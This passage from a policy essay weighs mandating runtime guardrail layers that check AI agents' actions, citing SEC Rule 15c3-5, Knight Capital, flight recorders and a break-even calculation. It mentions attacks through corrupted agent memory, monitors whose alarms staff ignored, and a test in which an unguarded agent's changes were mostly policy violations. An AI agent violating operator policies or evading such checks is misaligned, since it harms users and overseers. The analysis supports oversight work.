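He acknowledges that the EU AI Act prescribes no technical design, so his argument is about what oversight needs to be effective. He also develops Vaara, an open-source tool of this kind. His example shows that checking each action is not enough if the layer has no memory, because the theft is visible only in the sequence of actions.

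Remy Wehrung replied on the forum by asking why anyone had given the agent all three permissions. He wanted operators to justify the authority they delegate, and he feared that checking every action would lead to permanent surveillance and slow useful work. He pointed out that banks don't review every keystroke of their employees. Sirkkavaara replied that banks do score every transaction automatically and send only a small fraction to a person. He added that outsiders cannot verify an operator's justification for the permissions without a record of how the agent used them.

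The two largely agreed in the end that agents need both careful permissions and runtime checks. Permissions should come first for many operators, since an agent that cannot delete data needs no rule about deletion.

### Records that investigators can compare

A mandate could also standardise what agents record. Chu describes existing tool-call logs as too inconsistent for investigators to trace responsibility, and cites a benchmark in which every framework tested lost at least 30% of the evidence about what caused an action. In the Hugging Face case, investigators made the connection by comparing evidence from two companies. A common format would make such comparisons faster, especially when agents from several companies act on the same system.

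A guardrail layer would add denied proposals and the rule behind each decision to an agent's logs, which would help show what the agent tried to do. But a law could require comparable records without requiring anything that blocks actions, so the value of these records is mainly an argument for compulsory logs.

### What AI companies have asked for

In July 2025 Anthropic favoured transparency rules and opposed "rigid government-imposed standards", arguing that methods for evaluating models become outdated within months, according to Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025). By June 2026 Anthropic was asking for binding duties on the largest developers. The duties would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have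 to test for catastrophic risks, publish the results, engage an independent evaluator and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

OpenAI followed in September, when Lehane (2026), its chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Lehane says developers should have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and show that their safeguards work. Lehane would apply the national rules only to the handful of laboratories building the most capable systems, and warns against using them to restrict open models.

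OpenAI's monitoring proposal comes closest to a guardrail layer, but a laboratory could satisfy it with a monitor that raises an alarm after the action. An alarm achieves little if staff let the activity continue, as they did after OpenAI's June alert before the Hugging Face break-in. Neither company has asked for a law requiring ordinary businesses to check each of their agents' actions before it takes effect.

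Critics close to the White House say the companies want rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. The exemptions for small developers in both proposals partly address this criticism. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest US state bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Industry influence could explain this pattern, but so could lawmakers' caution about a new technology.

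Relying on voluntary promises has problems too. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises over the past two years. California has since created a framework for independent evaluators and auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on the day OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. These auditors could eventually test guardrail layers as well.

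### Partial coverage and false assurance

A mandatory layer could make agents more dangerous if people trusted it too much. An operator who believes the law has made agents safe might give an agent access to live systems even though the gateway checks only one of the many routes to them. Koch warns that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its agent still lacks meaningful runtime controls. A mandate would invite the same result if an inspector could verify compliance by looking for a product name.

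Chu goes further and claims to prove that a control in one part of an agent cannot detect an attack on another part. For example, a check on tool calls would not detect that someone had corrupted the agent's memory weeks earlier. But a layer can sometimes stop an attack without detecting it. The daily cap blocks a transfer of 600 euros whether the cause is a corrupted memory or a false invoice, though it would not block a transfer of 400 euros to a fraudster.

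Mandating a test of the layer as well as the layer itself would make false assurance less likely. An auditor would attempt forbidden actions through every route the agent could use, and would also attempt permitted actions, because a layer that denies everything would pass the first test. A gate can also be mostly wrong even when the overall success rate is good, like the baggage gate that Reddy and colleagues audited. But auditors would have to repeat the tests whenever the tools changed, which could cost more than the layer.

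### Fixing a design too early

Researchers are still replacing one another's designs within months. CaMeL looked promising in 2025, and a lawmaker might reasonably have chosen it as the basis for a legal standard. When Zhang and colleagues ran an adapted version on the newer AgentDyn benchmark, it completed none of the ordinary tasks with any of four models. Their adaptation may have contributed to this, but an operator legally required to use CaMeL's design would have had few ways to respond.

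Prescribing the rules would be riskier still. ActGov's rules blocked most ordinary work when applied to an unfamiliar benchmark. A single policy written for banks, hospitals and software companies could cause similar problems.

A law can avoid much of this by specifying what the layer must do. A rule that "no transfer takes effect until a check outside the model has approved it" would allow a gateway, an in-process engine or a control in the bank's own systems. Das also leaves the choice of hardware and software open. Anderson described the underlying principle in 1972, long before AI agents existed. However, a general rule creates uncertainty, because an operator may not learn whether its layer was adequate until a regulator or court decides.

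### Small firms and self-hosted agents

Free software such as Microsoft's toolkit reduces the cost of installing a layer, but someone still has to write and maintain the rules. In the main AgentDyn test by Zhang and colleagues, which used human-reviewed rules, the agent completed 60% of ordinary tasks. When three other models wrote the rules without human review, it completed between 28% and 53%, and attacks succeeded equally rarely. These unreviewed rules also had fewer rounds of revision and less training data. Still, a small firm without experts would probably get results closer to these, so its agent would complete fewer tasks under the same legal requirement than the agent of a firm with experts.

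Exempting small firms would reduce this burden but leave a gap, because a one-person company can run an agent that empties a customer's account. A better threshold would depend on what the agent can do. The law could require a layer for large transfers but not for calendar entries, whatever the firm's size. It could also place the duty on whoever deploys an agent, so that volunteers who publish open-source code would not have to guarantee every use of it.

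People who run an open model on their own computer could leave the layer out, and a regulator would rarely find out. For some actions, the organisation that receives the request can run the check instead. A bank, for example, can refuse any transfer that lacks a valid permission, regardless of what software sent it. This approach would avoid restricting open models, a restriction that is one of Lehane's concerns. However, the bank would have less information than the assistant's own layer about why the user wanted the payment, and no outside organisation receives a request when a self-hosted agent acts on files on its owner's disk.

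### Control over the rules and the logs

Whoever writes the policy decides what users can do with their agents. A shopping platform could block purchases from a competitor and call the rule a fraud control. A government could require agents to refuse to send messages to a banned organisation. A mandate would make such rules harder to escape, since switching off the layer would be illegal.

Wehrung wants the oversight software to be open to inspection, because otherwise operators would have to prove compliance with systems they cannot check. Sirkkavaara agrees and suggests publishing its code. Open code would not reveal a hidden policy, so users would also need to see the rules that apply to them and be able to challenge a denial. Publishing a daily cap does little harm, because knowing the limit doesn't help anyone exceed it, but publishing a model judge's exact threshold could help an attacker.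 The simplest protection is to make few rules compulsory and leave the rest to the user.

Compulsory logs also raise a privacy worry, because the payment assistant's log would reveal the user's doctor, political donations and debts. Employers, police and intruders might want to read it. The law could limit storage periods, require encryption and allow access only after an incident or a court order. It could also let operators keep each log on the user's device, though the user could then delete evidence. These measures reduce the danger but don't remove it, because a useful record of someone's payments is always sensitive.

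### A common point of failure

If most operators met a mandate by buying the same product, one fault could affect all of them at once. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. If a widely used guardrail layer failed and blocked every action, it could stop payments across an industry. If it failed and let actions through unchecked, an attacker could exploit the same gap at every operator that used it.

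If the law specifies what the layer must do, operators can use different products, and they can test updates on a few machines first. This lowers the risk of many systems failing at once, though different products may still share the same software library or judge model. Operators also need a plan for when the layer is down. Das would have dangerous systems default to doing nothing, which is sensible for firing a weapon but less so for an agent that has to close a valve to prevent a flood. A mandate for infrastructure would therefore need to specify a safe state for each system.

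### The market access rule and Knight Capital

Automated trading provides the closest precedent. Some brokers used to let customers send unchecked orders to an exchange under the broker's name. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this practice with Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010. Brokers must have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size suggests an error. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks directly. They apply whatever software the trader uses, so a similar check at the point of access can cover self-hosted systems.

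On 1 August 2012, about a year after the rule took effect, the broker Knight Capital installed new trading software incorrectly. While handling 212 customer orders, its system sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. According to the SEC, Knight had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving its system with customers' orders. An internal account had a position limit of $2 million, but no automatic control linked that limit to the company's total exposure. Before trading began that morning, the system had also sent 97 emails pointing to the error, but staff did not act on them.

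The Knight case shows that a mandate does not guarantee a working layer. It also supports the mandate, because the kind of check the rule required could have stopped the orders within seconds, and the rule gave the SEC grounds to fine Knight $12 million. One failure does not show how many faulty orders the rule has stopped at other brokers.

The comparison fits the payment assistant well because a transfer, like a stock order, has a few clear fields and has to go through a licensed company. It fits a coding agent less well, since the effects of a shell command may be unclear until it runs, and the command need not pass through anyone else's system.

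### Flight recorders

US aviation regulators needed three attempts to make flight recorders mandatory. They withdrew a 1941 rule during the war because airlines could not get parts or maintain the equipment. A second rule, adopted in 1947, lasted less than a year because no reliable recorder was available. The third, adopted in 1957, stayed in place. This history supports the warning against mandating an immature technology, but it also shows that a failed mandate need not prevent a later one from succeeding.

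Early flight recorders stored only a few measurements. When a Boeing 737 crashed near Colorado Springs in 1991, its recorder held five, and investigators could not at first determine the cause. In 1997 regulators required far more measurements, up to 88 for new aircraft. A log standard for agents would probably also need to grow as investigators learned which facts were missing. Aviation is also a model for privacy, since US law bars accident investigators from publishing cockpit voice recordings.

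The precedent of flight recorders supports mandatory logs much more than mandatory guardrails that can block actions, because a recorder cannot wrongly stop a pilot from acting. Aviation also has an independent agency that investigates crashes and knows how to read the recorders. No comparable agency examines agents' logs, and the organisation under investigation often writes them.

### Positive train control

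Positive train control automatically brakes a train if the driver is about to violate certain safety limits. Congress made it compulsory on many US railway lines in 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people. The law required the system to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, entry into work zones, and movement through a wrongly set switch, but it let railways choose the technology.

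Congress extended the original deadline from the end of 2015 to 2018, with a possible further extension to 2020, and the railways finished in December 2020. One company's locomotives had to work on another's tracks, and the railways needed radio frequencies and thousands of antennas. Freight companies put their spending at more than $10 billion. In 2010 the Federal Railroad Administration had estimated that costs over 20 years would be roughly 20 times the safety benefits.

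The delay also led to deaths. Derailments killed eight people in Philadelphia in 2015 and three in Washington State in 2017, and investigators concluded that positive train control would have prevented both. This history is a reason not to set a deadline before systems from different companies can work together, even when the law leaves the design open.

Trains run on a fixed network with known speed limits, so software can determine exactly when a train is about to break a rule. An agent can achieve the same effect in many ways, and a check may cover only some of them. A guardrail layer would be much cheaper to install than a train control system because it needs no trackside equipment. But a railway line's speed limits rarely change, whereas an operator may give its agent new tools every month and have to revise the rules each time.

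### An illustrative break-even sum

Whether a mandate is worthwhile depends heavily on how often agents propose harmful actions. Let *q* be the share of checked actions that are harmful, *s* the additional share of harmful actions that the layer stops, and *f* the share of permitted actions that it wrongly denies. The layer breaks even when

average harm ÷ cost of a wrongful denial = (1 − *q*) × *f* ÷ (*q* × *s*).

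Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and that *s* is 90.6 percentage points and *f* is 11.1%, as in Jing's experiment. In 10,000 actions, the layer would stop about 0.9 harmful ones and wrongly deny about 1,110 permitted ones. The average harm would have to be about 1,200 times as bad as a wrongful denial for the layer's benefits to equal its drawbacks.

If each wrongful denial cost a user 2 euros' worth of time, the average harm would have to exceed about 2,450 euros to justify checking everything with this layer. For an assistant whose harmful actions cost at most 500 euros, doing so would cause more harm than good. Users would also look for ways around the layer, and Koch expects people to bypass controls that make a system unusable.

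The result changes if the layer checks only high-stakes actions, such as transfers to new recipients. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 actions fall into this group and they include the harmful one:

| Harmful share of checked actions | Break-even ratio |
|---|---:|
| 1 in 10,000 (every action checked) | 1,225 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 122 |
| 1 in 100 (only high-stakes actions checked) | 12 |

The layer still stops 0.9 harmful actions but now wrongly denies only 11. At the same cost of 2 euros per wrong denial, the average harm needs to exceed only about 24 euros to justify the layer. This assumes that the operator has chosen the right group of actions to check. If half of the harmful actions fell outside that group, the layer would never check them, and the number of wrong denials per harmful action stopped would double to about 24.

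Some agents break rules much more often. In an airline test, *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into gates, found that two thirds of the changes an unguarded agent made were violations. At that rate, the break-even ratio is about 0.06, so a gate would be worthwhile even if a violation did far less harm than a wrongful denial. With the gate, the agent made a third as many changes but passed more of the tests, which suggests that violations did not drop simply because the agent had stopped doing its job.

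The inputs are rough. Jing's 11.1% comes from only 54 ordinary operations, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 22%, which would put the first ratio anywhere from roughly 600 to 2,500. The 90.6 points come from deliberately disguised operations and include the effect of a sandbox. A more accurate layer would have a much lower ratio. Anthropic measured that auto mode stopped 83% of unauthorised actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones, which would reduce the ratio for checking every action to about 48. The calculation leaves out the cost of building, running and auditing the layer.

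Even a favourable ratio does not by itself justify a mandate, because an operator might install the layer anyway. Suppose the operator bears all the losses from wrongful denials but only a tenth of the harm, and outsiders bear the rest. For high-stakes actions, the layer then benefits society if the average harm is more than 12 times the loss from a wrongful denial, but it benefits the operator only if the ratio is above about 121. Between those two values, a mandate would require a worthwhile check that the operator would otherwise skip. Above 121, the operator has enough reason to install the layer without a law, and below 12 a mandate would do more harm than good.
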